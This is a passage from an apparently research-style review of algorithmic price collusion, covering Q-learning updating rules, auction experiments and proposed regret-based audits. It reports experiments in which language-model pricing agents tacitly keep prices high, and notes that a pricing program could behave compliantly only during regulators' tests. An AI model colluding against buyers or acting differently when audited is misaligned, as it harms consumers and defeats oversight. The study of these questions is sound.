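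An error in the estimated slope of demand can persist because the model's predictions remain accurate as long as the two firms' prices keep moving together. Other errors tend to correct themselves. If a firm overestimates the overall level of demand, its sales fall short of the prediction and the next fit corrects the model. Random variation in sales averages out if the price varies enough.

This also explains how the crude rule of Asker and colleagues can do better than a fitted demand curve. Its limits may be far from the true profits, but when demand isn't random, they never move an estimate past the true value. A firm that charges 7 and makes the sale may be slow to learn that 9 would have earned nothing, but it doesn't wrongly conclude that undercutting is unprofitable. A demand curve with a slope of −0.6 gives a specific profit for every price and leads to that error.

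### Price tests when rivals also test

A firm can try to measure the slope directly by testing prices. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) studies sellers who all do this at once. Each seller varies its price slightly around a current level for a batch of periods and fits a linear demand model to the results. It then moves part of the way toward the price that is optimal under that model. True demand may be nonlinear, as with logit, and each seller may observe all, some or none of its rivals' prices.

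The estimated slope depends on whether the firms change their prices at the same time. Suppose both firms in the linear example switch between 1.50 and 1.60 from hour to hour. If they always switch together, each sells 1.60 units at the low price and 1.54 at the high one, so the slope appears to be −0.6. If each firm instead picks one of the two prices every hour, independently and with equal probability, the rival's average price is the same whether a firm charges 1.50 or 1.60, and the test gives the correct slope of −1. If the firms charge the same price in three quarters of all hours, k is 0.5 and the slope appears to be −0.8.

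Light and Wang prove that, under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to a conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each seller behaves as if its rivals would change their prices by a fixed proportion of its own price change. The proportion comes from the correlation between the sellers' tests, though the sellers hold no such belief about their rivals. In the linear example it equals k, so prices settle at the values in the table above.

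Longer tests only measure the wrong slope more precisely. Smaller price changes don't help either, because k stays the same if both firms shrink theirs in proportion. Asker and colleagues recommend test prices that differ too little to affect rivals' pricing. This can keep rivals from reacting to a test, but it doesn't help if they are already running their own tests on the same schedule.

Firms can end up on the same schedule without planning to. Light and Wang point out that marketplaces limit how often software can request data and update prices, so many programs reprice in batches. Pricing services may also update many clients at once, and events such as Black Friday move many prices together. These are plausible reasons to expect correlated tests, but they don't show how strong the correlation is in practice.

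A firm can protect its own estimate by randomizing when it changes its prices, independently of its rival. Its tests are then uncorrelated with the rival's, even if the rival follows a fixed schedule, unless the rival's software reacts during a test. A firm that can post more than one price at a time can also show different prices to two randomly chosen groups of customers at once, provided both groups face the same rival price.

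Observing rivals' prices and including them in the model also removes the bias, as long as the firms' prices don't always move together. If two firms always switch between high and low prices together, no regression can separate the effects of their prices, even with complete data.

When sellers observe only some of their rivals, prices can fall below the competitive level. Light and Wang describe small sellers who all observe one large seller but not each other. For illustration, suppose all price tests are the same size, and each small seller's tests have a correlation of 0.7 with the large seller's and 0.3 with another small seller's. After accounting for the large seller's price, an increase of 1 in one small seller's price coincides with an average fall of 0.37 in the other's. The first seller doesn't observe that fall, so it overestimates how many customers it would lose by raising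 its price, and charges too little.

Even a well-randomized test measures only how buyers respond at the rival's current price. A brief test that the rival doesn't notice can't show an algorithm with memory and foresight how the rival would react to a lasting price cut.

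## Does the result hold in auctions, in deployment and for newer AI agents?

Most of the algorithms discussed so far set prices for sellers, keep their estimates in a table, and compete against the same rival throughout. Deployed software may instead bid in auctions, compete against rivals it never trained with, or run on a neural network or language model.

### First-price and second-price auctions

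Websites sell much of their advertising space by auction, and advertisers commonly use software to bid. The bidders are buyers, so they gain and the auctioneer loses when bids stay low.

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulates two bidders who repeatedly compete for an item worth 1 to each of them. They choose from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction, or the loser's bid in a second-price auction. In both formats, the only equilibrium of a single auction is for both to bid 0.95. The bidders use Q-learning with no memory, β = 0.99, high starting estimates, and random exploration that fades over time.

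With realized-payoff updating, second-price auctions earned the competitive revenue of 0.95 on average over 1,000 runs, while first-price auctions earned only 0.24. At a revenue of 0.24, each bidder makes a profit of 0.38 per auction, compared with 0.025 if both bid 0.95 and 0.475 if both bid 0.05. The profit index is therefore about 0.79, the same as in the original price experiment.

The exact match is a coincidence, but the first-price auction and Bertrand games are nearly the same. A bidder that wins a first-price auction with a bid of b keeps 1 − b, just as a seller keeps its margin, and in both games an offer slightly better than the rival's wins everything. So the first-price result is close to a replication of the Bertrand result, with random exploration and a high β added.

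In 500 runs of a first-price auction, counterfactual updating brought bids close to the competitive level, the same effect it had in the Bertrand market. Xu and Zhao's proof for counterfactual learners without memory also covers first-price auctions between bidders who value the item equally.

Counterfactuals are easier to calculate in a first-price auction than in a price market. A bidder that knows its value for the item needs only the rival's bid, not a demand model. If the item is worth 1 to the bidder, any bid b above the rival's would have earned 1 − b, and any bid below it would have earned nothing. Google began telling bidders the lowest winning bid when it moved its Ad Manager auctions to the first-price format in 2019. This information helps only if a bidder's algorithm uses it to update its estimates for bids it didn't make.

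### Why second-price auctions stay competitive

In second-price auctions, realized-payoff updating was enough to produce competitive bids. Suppose two bidders each value the item at 1 and bid 0.20, earning 0.40 on average. In a second-price auction, any higher bid wins and earns 0.80. In a first-price auction, a bid of 0.25 earns 0.75, but a bid of 0.80 earns only 0.20, so trying higher bids at random often lowers the payoff and makes outbidding look unprofitable.

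Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether this explains the difference by letting the algorithms experiment only with neighboring bids, and the results barely changed. They conclude that the winner's incentives matter more. In a first-price auction, the winner gains by lowering its bid to just above the loser's, so after a bidding war the two bids can drift down and meet again at a low level. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the same amount whatever it bids, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid.

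Xu and Zhao offer a different explanation. In their theory, bidders in both formats eventually reach the competitive bid if rare exploration continues forever, but they take far longer in the first-price auction. Xu and Zhao also simulated auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. As the weight on the winner's own bid rose, the number of random choices needed to reach the competitive bid went from about one to more than 10,000, even when the bidders tried only their best replies. The time grew much faster when the bidders also tried excessively high bids.

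The exploration schedule in the auction experiments gives each bidder only about 125 random choices per run, so slow convergence could easily explain the low bids. In a longer test with exploration that never faded, each bidder made about 100,000 random choices over 100 million auctions, and first-price bids were still low most of the time. This result doesn't settle whether the bidders cycle among low bids indefinitely or need even longer to stop.

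### Search ads and unequal bidders

Counterfactual updating seems to have the opposite effect in a study of search advertising. In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues simulated three advertisers competing for two slots on a results page. The top slot brings five clicks and the other brings two. A click is worth 3 to the high-value advertiser, 2 to the middle one and 1 to the low-value one. The slots are sold in a generalized second-price auction, where each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click.

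The auction has many equilibria. In the one economists usually take as the competitive benchmark, the middle-value advertiser bids 1.6 and the low-value advertiser bids 1, so the auctioneer earns 5 × 1.6 + 2 × 1 = 10. The table shows average results over 50 runs for each kind of algorithm.

| Updating rule | What the algorithm remembers | β | Middle advertiser's bid | Auctioneer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
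| Counterfactual | All bids in the last auction | 0.95 | 1.20 | 7.20 |
| Counterfactual | All bids in the last auction | 0 | 1.47 | 8.57 |
| Counterfactual | Nothing | 0.95 | 1.49 | 8.65 |
| Realized-payoff | The last price it paid | 0.95 | 1.36 | 7.87 |
| Realized-payoff | Nothing | 0.95 | 1.51 | 8.76 |

Decarolis and colleagues emphasize the difference between the first and last rows. If the auctioneer hides the bids, advertisers can neither remember them nor calculate counterfactuals, and revenue rises by 22%, from 7.20 to 8.76. This clearly shows the effect of hiding information, but it is weak evidence about the updating rule, because the two rows also differ in memory.

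The rows without memory give a cleaner comparison. Revenue is 8.65 with counterfactual updating and 8.76 with realized-payoff updating, a gap well within the margin of error, so the updating rule by itself makes little or no difference in this auction. Counterfactual updating lowers revenue only in combination with memory and foresight. Memory also seems to lower revenue under realized-payoff updating, since remembering just the last price paid accounts for more than half of the drop from 8.76 to 7.20. There is no result for realized-payoff updating with a full memory of the bids, which would show how much the updating rule adds.

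### How the middle advertiser learns to bid low

The high-value advertiser pays the middle advertiser's bid, and the middle advertiser pays the low-value advertiser's bid. The low-value advertiser wins nothing at any bid below the middle advertiser's, so all those bids earn it zero profit and its bid drifts among them.

If the middle advertiser bids 1.2, the low-value advertiser's bid ranges from 0.2 to 1 and averages 0.6, so the middle advertiser earns (2 − 0.6) × 2 = 2.8. If it bid 1.6, the low-value bid could range up to 1.4. With all those bids equally likely, the average would be 0.8 and the middle advertiser would earn 2.4. The middle advertiser therefore gains by keeping its bid down, although most of the benefit goes to the high-value advertiser, whose profit rises from 7.46 to 9.

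Decarolis and colleagues ran algorithms with memory, foresight and counterfactual updating, and forced the middle advertiser's algorithm to raise its bid from 1.2 to 1.6 for one period. The low-value advertiser's algorithm responded with a higher bid, which raised the middle advertiser's price. All three algorithms returned to their old bids within two to five periods. In the first version of the paper, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2023) attributed the low bids to punishment and reward. In the later version, they give counterfactual updating a larger role, but when either memory or foresight was missing, revenue returned almost to its level under realized-payoff updating.

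### Do several equilibria explain the difference?

Xu and Zhao argue that this result differs from the Bertrand result because the search-ad auction has several equilibria. Their proof requires a single equilibrium, and they leave open which of the auction's equilibria each updating rule would lead to.

A quick check supports the first part of this argument. With counterfactual updating, memory and foresight, typical final bids are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6:

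- The high-value advertiser earns 9. It would earn (3 − 0.6) × 2 = 4.8 in the second slot.
- The middle advertiser earns 2.8. It would earn (2 − 1.8) × 5 = 1 in the top slot.
- The low-value advertiser earns nothing. It would lose 0.4 by outbidding the middle one.

No bidder gains by changing only its own bid, so this is an equilibrium of the one-period auction. Typical bids under realized-payoff updating, such as 2, 1.6 and 0.6, also form an equilibrium. Both outcomes are therefore competitive in the sense used for prices, even though both yield less than the benchmark of 10. They are consistent with the proof that counterfactual learners with β = 0 can settle only at a one-period equilibrium.

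But the existence of several equilibria doesn't explain why the algorithms reach one rather than another. The table suggests that memory and foresight matter more for that than the updating rule. The way an algorithm chooses between bids it rates equally also has a large effect. When Decarolis and colleagues had algorithms break these ties by picking the lowest bid, revenue with full information fell to 6.4. When the algorithms picked the highest bid instead, it rose to 8, and revenue with realized-payoff algorithms without memory averaged exactly 10.

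Hiding the bids also raised revenue in other auctions, by 38% under a different payment rule and by 82% with very unequal slots. Those comparisons also changed memory and the updating rule at the same time.

### Playing against an unfamiliar rival

Two algorithms that learn together can adapt to each other's behavior. But a firm would more likely train its algorithm in a simulation, where mistakes cost the firm no money, and then release it against algorithms it did not train against.

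Asker and colleagues tested this in a market with identical goods, a cost of 2 and 15 possible prices from 2 to 10. The highest competitive price is 2.57. The algorithms remembered the last prices and had a β of 0.95, and each made about 100,000 random choices in training. They then picked two algorithms at random that had been trained with the same updating rule, let them compete for 10,000 periods without exploration, and repeated this 1,000 times. In some tests they changed the slope of the demand curve at random, keeping the monopoly price at 10. The table shows the average market price, which is the lower of the two firms' prices.

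| Setting | Realized-payoff updating | Counterfactual updating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9.08 | 3.91 | 5.17 |
| New rival, no further learning, random demand | 4.71 | 3.10 | 1.61 |
| New rival, continued learning, random demand | 4.76 | 3.94 | 0.82 |
| New rival, continued learning, same demand as in training | 6.29 | 3.66 | 2.63 |

The new rival causes most of the fall. Without further learning, keeping demand as it was in training barely changes the average prices, which are then 4.73 and 3.13.

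Asker and colleagues don't test why prices fall, but one possible reason is how these algorithms store their strategies. A trained table specifies a price for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the last period, and the high price lasts only if both algorithms keep choosing it. Suppose one firm's algorithm ended training at a price of 10 and the other's at 8.86. The cheaper firm makes all the sales, and both algorithms then look up the pair (10, 8.86), which they may have rarely encountered late in training. Each charges whatever price happens to have the highest estimate for that pair. In the simulations, at least one firm's price kept cycling, and the two firms charged different prices.

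The realized-payoff algorithms produced an average market price of 4.71, close to the average of about 4.58 that two firms would produce by picking independently and at random from the 15 prices. The algorithms don't choose at random, but little seems to remain of the coordination that had kept the price at 9.08.

The difference between the rules shrinks mainly because the realized-payoff price started further above the competitive price of 2.57. The new rival reduced the excess over that price by about 67% with realized-payoff updating and 60% with counterfactual updating, so in relative terms it disrupted both kinds of algorithm about equally.

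### Does it help to change the rule after training?

Asker and colleagues also let algorithms trained with one rule continue learning with the other. These are the average prices with random demand:

| Rule used in training | Realized-payoff updating after release | Counterfactual updating after release |
|---|---|---|
| Realized-payoff | 4.76 | 4.62 |
| Counterfactual | 4.31 | 3.94 |

The updating rule used in training affects the price more here than the rule used afterwards. Switching an algorithm from realized-payoff to counterfactual updating after training lowers the price by only 0.14, while using counterfactual updating in training lowers it by 0.45. One reason may be that 10,000 periods is short for a table with 3,375 estimates. Realized-payoff updating revises each estimate about three times on average, and rarely visited rows change little.

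The updating rule used after training matters more if demand stays the same. Switching the realized-payoff algorithms to counterfactual updating then lowers the price from 6.29 to 4.71. So realized-payoff learners seem able to rebuild some of their high prices with a new partner in a stable market, and counterfactual updating largely prevents this.

All of these rivals came from the same training program. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) sets up a broader test with pretrained Q-learning, UCB and language-model strategies that adapt to a new opponent at different speeds. One of its categories covers strategies that collude with their training partner but that a best-responding rival can easily exploit. Hartline and colleagues cite experiments by Luo and co-authors (2026) in which all three kinds of algorithm reached high prices much sooner when they started with pretrained strategies.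 Pretraining can therefore speed up collusion, even though a random change of partner disrupts it.

Evidence from real markets doesn't settle which effect is stronger. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) cites a study by Assad and co-authors of German petrol stations. Margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted algorithmic pricing, but didn't change significantly when only one did. The increase took a couple of years. This suggests that interaction between algorithms can raise prices after release, but a rise in margins doesn't show what the software learned from.

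### Neural networks revise many estimates at once

A table stores a separate estimate for each price, so a profit earned at 8.89 does not change the estimate for 8.79. A neural network calculates all its estimates from shared parameters, so adjusting them after one observation also changes the estimates for other prices.

Frick studies one such method, soft actor-critic. One network, the critic, estimates the long-run value of each price given the last prices, and another, the actor, learns to choose prices with high estimated values. The algorithms can charge any price in a continuous range and explore more where their estimates are less certain. They learn from batches of past observations and maximize average profit over time. The market is from Calvano and colleagues' experiments, and each algorithm observes only market prices and its own profit.

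These algorithms could settle on collusive prices within about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. At one period per hour, that is still almost six years. When Frick tested price cuts by individual firms, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable in 36% of cases. In the other cases, the firm typically gained only hundredths of a percent from the cut.

Frick describes actor-critic methods as "closer to" synchronous learning because each revision affects every estimate. They are closer in how many estimates they revise, but they don't calculate what an untried price would have earned against the rival's actual price. They extrapolate from the prices they have charged, when the rival may have been charging something else. If the two firms' prices have moved together, these methods could learn the wrong slope, as can happen when fitting a demand curve, although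 Frick doesn't test this.

The high prices don't contradict the original result for counterfactual updating either, because these algorithms remember past prices and care about future profit.

Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, come closer to comparing updating rules. Their neural-network bidders have to calculate what other bids would have earned, while their Q-learners need only the realized reward. Given enough information, the neural networks bid lower and left the auctioneer with less revenue, but the two kinds of bidder also differ in how they store and generalize what they learn. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar limitation for this question, because it compares Q-learning tables with two deep-learning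 methods rather than two updating rules within one method.

None of these studies holds the network fixed and changes only whether it trains on realized or counterfactual profits.

### Language models that set prices

Language models remove the long learning phase. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The market again follows Calvano and colleagues. Its demand formula implies a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92, before adjusting for the currency unit, which varied between runs.

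In each period, the model receives its cost, a price ceiling, the notes it wrote in the previous period, and up to 100 periods of history with both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It then explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price. The instructions tell it to maximize long-run profit and don't mention collusion or retaliation. They don't give it the demand function or reveal that the rival is also a language model.

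Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. The first repeated that the model should avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. With the first version, they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profit came close to the monopoly level.

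The high prices also appeared with noisy demand, unequal firms, different pricing agents, and instructions to discount the future. Fish and colleagues obtained similar results in first-price auctions and with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model set to reason at length.

### Can these agents reason about prices they haven't tried?

A language-model agent has no obvious equivalent of an updating rule. Its parameters stay fixed during the experiment, and it has no table of payoff estimates. Only the text it receives (the market history and its own notes) changes. That text includes the rival's prices, which a realized-payoff learner doesn't use, but the model has to infer demand, which exact counterfactual updating needs as an input.

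When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first set of instructions whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the agents consistently answered yes. That basic information about untried prices was enough to keep prices fairly low among the simplest algorithms of Asker and colleagues. The language models still priced high, so a lack of this information is unlikely to explain their high prices.

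Fish and colleagues found evidence for another one, the fear of a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans, 239 mentioned price wars. Of those, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of the 221 came from agents given the instructions that produced higher prices.

Such a correlation doesn't show that the text affects the price, so they also ran an experiment. They returned to an early period of a completed run, deleted the agent's notes and inserted a single sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. Inserting text about undercutting or exploration had the opposite effect. The agents also behaved as if they were rewarding and punishing each other. They tended to lower their price after a rival lowered its own and raise it after a rival raised its own,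 and this response faded over several periods.

The experiment is good evidence that concern about price wars can raise prices, but it doesn't measure how much of the original increase came from that concern. Explicit references to price wars made up less than 0.3% of the sentences. Agents might also avoid undercutting for reasons they don't write down.

Similar agents seem to sustain high prices most easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found prices above the competitive level when both language-model agents were patient and otherwise alike, and a check with GPT-5-mini gave the same pattern. Differences between the agents generally weakened collusion, but a difference in model size alone did not. It could even strengthen collusion, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

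None of these language-model experiments varies the feedback the way the original experiments varied the updating rule. An experiment could easily do this by showing each agent in one group only its own profit after each period, and showing agents in another group also what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. If the agents avoid undercutting mainly because they expect retaliation, the extra information may have little effect on their prices, since it doesn't include how the rival would respond.

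## Would a firm choose counterfactual updating, and could anyone require it?

In the simplest markets, buyers pay far less when firms use counterfactual updating. A firm choosing its own software cares about profit, which the lower prices reduce.

### Choosing between the two rules

With identical goods, a single counterfactual learner is enough to bring both firms' prices down to 2.13. Asker and colleagues model this as a game in which each firm picks an updating rule and then runs its algorithm. Their table shows 8.12 for each firm if both pick realized-payoff updating and 2.13 otherwise. They label these numbers payoffs, but the numbers must be prices, because two firms sharing this market can't earn more than 4 each. The corresponding profits are as follows.

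| | B uses realized-payoff updating | B uses counterfactual updating |
|---|---|---|
| A uses realized-payoff updating | 3.06 each | 0.065 each |
| A uses counterfactual updating | 0.065 each | 0.065 each |

Realized-payoff updating is weakly dominant. Firm A never earns less with it, and earns much more if firm B uses it too. If B uses counterfactual updating, A earns the same either way, so both firms using counterfactual updating is also an equilibrium.

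With differentiated goods and logit demand, realized-payoff updating is strictly dominant. Two realized-payoff learners end at a median price of 8.59 and two counterfactual learners at 2.53. In a mixed pair, the median is 3.69 for the counterfactual firm and 4.10 for the realized-payoff firm. Putting these medians into the demand formula gives a rough idea of the profits:

| A's rule | A's profit if B uses realized-payoff updating | A's profit if B uses counterfactual updating |
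|---|---|---|
| Realized-payoff | 3.29 | 0.34 |
| Counterfactual | 1.42 | 0.27 |

One counterfactual learner therefore doesn't guarantee competitive prices when goods differ. At a price of 4.10, the realized-payoff firm still makes about 16% of the sales, which can be enough to keep it at that price. The counterfactual firm's price of 3.69 is close to the best reply to 4.10, so that firm has no reason to go lower.

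When one firm uses counterfactual updating and its rival uses realized-payoff updating, the first earns about four times as much as the second. A manager who judges pricing software by whether it beats the competitor would therefore pick counterfactual updating, even though the firm would earn more if both firms used realized-payoff updating.

These comparisons cover only the final prices. With identical goods, a mixed pair needs about 950 periods to settle, or more than two and a half years at one price change a day. Meanwhile, the realized-payoff firm keeps trying unprofitable prices while its rival undercuts it. Two realized-payoff learners need up to 4,600 periods to reach their high prices. A firm that chose realized-payoff updating for its long-run profit would have to accept years of poor results and trust its rival to do the same. Training in a simulation avoids the wait, but much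 of the price increase disappeared when trained algorithms were paired with an unfamiliar rival.

### Why another model gives the opposite answer

Wu and Zeevi study a similar choice and find that a firm should model its rival. Their sellers all fit demand curves to noisy sales data, and the only choice is whether to include rivals' prices in the curve. In the earlier market, a firm sells 2.5 − p + 0.4r units and the competitive profit is 2.44. A seller that ignores its rival has to experiment forever. If it adds a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3 to its price, it loses 0.03 per period, which puts it at −0.18 on the profit index. A seller that models its rival can shrink its experiments over time and earns the full 2.44 in the long run. Modelling the rival is therefore better whatever the rival does.

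The two answers differ mainly because firms that both choose the simpler method earn different profits in the two models. In the market of Asker and colleagues, both firms earn 3.06. In Wu and Zeevi's game, they earn slightly less than the competitive profit, because Wu and Zeevi assume that competition between the firms keeps their experiments from ever tapering off.

When both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, most of Wu and Zeevi's simulations ended above the competitive price. In that case, a firm that switched to the accurate model would probably lower both firms' profits toward 2.44, and its choice would look much more like the one Asker and colleagues describe.

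The studies also differ in what they compare. In Wu and Zeevi's model, a seller that ignores its rival still predicts the profit from every price, so it isn't a realized-payoff learner. Wu and Zeevi also score sellers by regret as well as profit, and a very profitable outcome can count as a failure when measured by regret. For example, two firms that share the market at a price of 8.34 earn 3.17 each, but each has a regret of about 3 because it could have undercut the other.

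### A simple rule against a learning rival

Both games let the firm choose between only two learning methods. A firm facing a learner that uses full feedback can do much better with a program that doesn't learn at all.

Suppose firm B in the original Bertrand market draws its price at random every period, charging 10 with probability 0.6 and 5.90 with probability 0.4. Firm A uses a no-regret algorithm such as exponential weights. A can undercut 5.90 and win every period, which earns 3.80. Or it can charge 9.90 and win only when B charges 10, which earns 0.6 × 7.90 = 4.74 on average. A learns to charge 9.90, so B wins whenever it charges 5.90 and earns 0.4 × 3.90 = 1.56 on average. That is 24 times the competitive profit of 0.065, which is what B would earn against a counterfactual learner if it used either updating rule. Buyers pay 8.30 on average.

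B never punishes A or otherwise reacts to it. A learns correctly and has neither external nor swap regret. The price is high because B is willing to give up 60% of the sales. The strategy still works against counterfactual updating with α = 0.1, but less well, because a few low prices in a row from B make A drop its price to 5.80 for a while.

Arunachaleswaran and co-authors (2024) show that prices can rise above the competitive level when only one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, even one with vanishing swap regret, and no seller threatens another. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) discusses this general result and adds that simple strategies that never change are enough to raise prices when the algorithm has only vanishing external regret.

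So a firm can't count on its rivals to choose counterfactual updating, and they may have good reasons to choose something else. If competitive prices depend on how algorithms learn, someone may have to require firms to use it.

### What the law looks for

US cartel law targets agreements between firms. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) describe how the courts came to require evidence of an agreement, usually overt communication. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that tacit collusion, where firms keep prices high without an agreement, is not in itself unlawful. Two firms that independently install realized-payoff learners and end up at 8.34 have made no agreement. A firm that picks such an algorithm because it expects high prices still acts alone. But a software vendor or marketplace already breaks the law if it coordinates sellers on an algorithm known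 to produce high prices, according to Hartline and colleagues, who cite the economist Joseph Harrington.

Harrington argued in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright, because a regulator can inspect a program but not a manager's thoughts. This would answer an objection from Judge Stephen Breyer, who asked in 1988 how a court could make a company choose prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". A person may be unable to do this, but a memoryless algorithm with counterfactual updating chooses prices this way.

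Recent legislation does not seem to address how pricing algorithms learn, at least as Hartline and colleagues describe it. They cite laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 and the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a US Senate bill from January 2025. They describe these measures as bans on pricing algorithms or on communication between them. Hartline and colleagues are critics of the measures, and the legal texts may be narrower than their summary.

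### Signs of a competitive design

Asker and colleagues suggest that a regulator, most likely with access to the code, could look for signs of a competitive design. Such a design would probably include a demand model based on statistical studies or price tests, and would use it to calculate what other prices would have earned. It would also maximize current rather than future profit and store little information about competitors' past actions. If the code isn't available, the regulator could feed the program various inputs and infer its design from the outputs.

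Some of these signs are ambiguous. An algorithm needs the rival's current price to calculate counterfactual profits exactly, but the risk of collusion grows if it can also vary its own price in response to the rival's. A regulator would have to check how the program uses the rival's price, not only whether it receives it. A demand model is also weak evidence by itself, since models that leave out the rival can raise prices to the joint-profit level.

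Inspection has practical problems too. Hartline and colleagues point out that reviewing source code is expensive, could expose trade secrets, and reveals little about a neural network. Tests with artificial inputs cover only a small part of what a program may encounter in the market. A firm could also design its program to comply only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

### Auditing the results

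Hartline and colleagues therefore propose to judge an algorithm by the data it produces in use. For every period, the seller records the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability its algorithm assigned to each possible price. The auditor doesn't need the code, a demand model or the rivals' prices.

The test measures swap regret, which they call calibrated regret:

1. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at each price. For the price it charged, the estimate is the quantity sold divided by the probability of charging that price, and for all other prices it is zero. As with EXP3, these estimates are correct on average.
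2. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most, and adds up the gains.
3. The auditor repeats this for every cost the seller could plausibly have and keeps the lowest total.
4. The seller passes if this total plus a margin of error is below a threshold.

The margin of error puts the burden of proof on the seller. If the algorithm rarely tries some prices, the estimates for them are unreliable, so the margin is large and the seller fails to meet the requirement. Any good algorithm can meet the requirement by occasionally choosing a price at random, which costs the seller some profit.

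The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. Suppose there are 10 prices of at most 1, sales of at most one unit per period, a target regret of 0.05 and a confidence level of 95%. If the algorithm charges every price at least 1% of the time, the formula of Hartline and colleagues requires about 6.8 billion periods, which is more than 200 years at one price per second. The formula covers the worst case, so a real audit might need far less data, but Hartline and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that the method suits mainly online markets with very frequent transactions.

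That paper also relaxes the requirement that the algorithm sometimes charge every price. A seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as a preference for 2.99 over 3.00. If the algorithm had no chance of charging a certain price in a period, the auditor assumes the sales figure least favorable to the seller, which is what the seller would have sold at the next lower price it might have charged. If there is no lower one, the auditor assumes the largest possible sales.

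The audit can fail a competitive firm. The counterfactual learners in the original experiments settle at a price of 2.13, never charge anything else, and sell half a unit each. With no evidence about higher prices, the auditor has to assume that the firm would also have sold half a unit at 10 and earned 4 instead of 0.065. To pass, the firm has to keep charging higher prices at random to show that they don't sell, although counterfactual updating was supposed to make such trials unnecessary.

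An auditor with more information could avoid this. Hartline and colleagues describe work by Chassang and co-authors on procurement auctions, where the auction rules and the record of all bids determine what another bid would have won. Chassang and Ortner have also proposed attaching a monitoring program to each pricing algorithm, so that the combination has no regret. Of these proposals, the monitoring program comes closest to requiring a particular way of learning. The audit tests only results, so a realized-payoff learner that happened to reach competitive prices could pass.

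### Costs that the auditor can't see

A seller passes if its prices make sense for at least one plausible cost, which leaves room for high prices. In the earlier example, a firm sells 8 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (its rival's price) units and has no costs. The competitive price is 2 and the monopoly price is 4. If both firms charge 4, each could gain a lot by undercutting the other. But if a firm's cost were 2.67 per unit, 4 would be its best reply to a rival's price of 4. If the auditor can't rule out that cost, two firms that charge the monopoly price can pass, because they would have no regret if their cost were 2.67.

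Hartline and colleagues show that ordinary Q-learning can produce such cases without deception. They simulated two memoryless realized-payoff learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, a discount factor of 0.99 and 1% random exploration. In most of the 100 runs, the firms ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would catch the seller, but one who found 0.3 plausible would clear it.

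They recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the market. Third-party software could also log the cost that each seller enters. Investigating costs makes the audit less automatic than it first appears. The audit was attractive partly as a *per se* rule, which prohibits a practice without inquiry into its effects. But an investigation of costs belongs to the slower "rule of reason", which weighs the circumstances of each case.

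### When only one firm complies

A weaker standard would be easier to meet but would let through more of the outcomes the audit is meant to catch. Hartline and colleagues give an example with the same costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognize buyers who place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned seller 1 more, so it has no external regret. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and a test of swap regret detects this.

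The problem can arise without private information. In their later paper, Hartline and colleagues construct a market where one seller steers a mean-based learner to high prices for a substantial share of periods. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and both have vanishing external regret, so both would comply with a regulation that required only vanishing external regret.

The strongest objection to a no-regret requirement concerns firms exempt from it. In the example with random prices of 10 and 5.90, firm A meets even the swap-regret standard, yet buyers still pay 8.30 on average. Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit would catch the other seller, B. Here it would, because B could have earned 7.80 in every period by charging 9.80. The requirement therefore has to cover every firm in the market. A rule that covered only learning algorithms would miss B, whose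 program doesn't learn.

A milder version could also keep regret below the auditor's threshold. In the market with the demand formula 8 − 3p + 2r, suppose B commits to a price of 2.29 and A learns its best reply, 2.10. Both prices are above the competitive price of 2, and profits rise from 12 each to about 12.2 for B and 13.2 for A. B's regret is only about 0.2 per period, less than 2% of its profit, so the auditor would need a strict threshold and a lot of data to detect it.

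The proposal would also prohibit some ordinary business reasoning. Hartline and colleagues consider it problematic for pricing algorithms to take into account how rivals would respond to a lasting change of strategy. Managers have always been free to consider how competitors will react, so a regulator would have to explain why a program may not.

### Would it help to restrict information?

Hartline and colleagues, who proposed the audit, also criticize the main alternative, which is to stop algorithms from exchanging information. They argue in their 2026 paper that competent learning inevitably creates valuable information, meaning that a learner's choices become correlated with its rival's and the learner earns more than any fixed action would have.

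Their proof uses a simple example. A player has three actions, and the situation changes halfway through the game:

| | Payoff in the first half | Payoff in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Action 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 |

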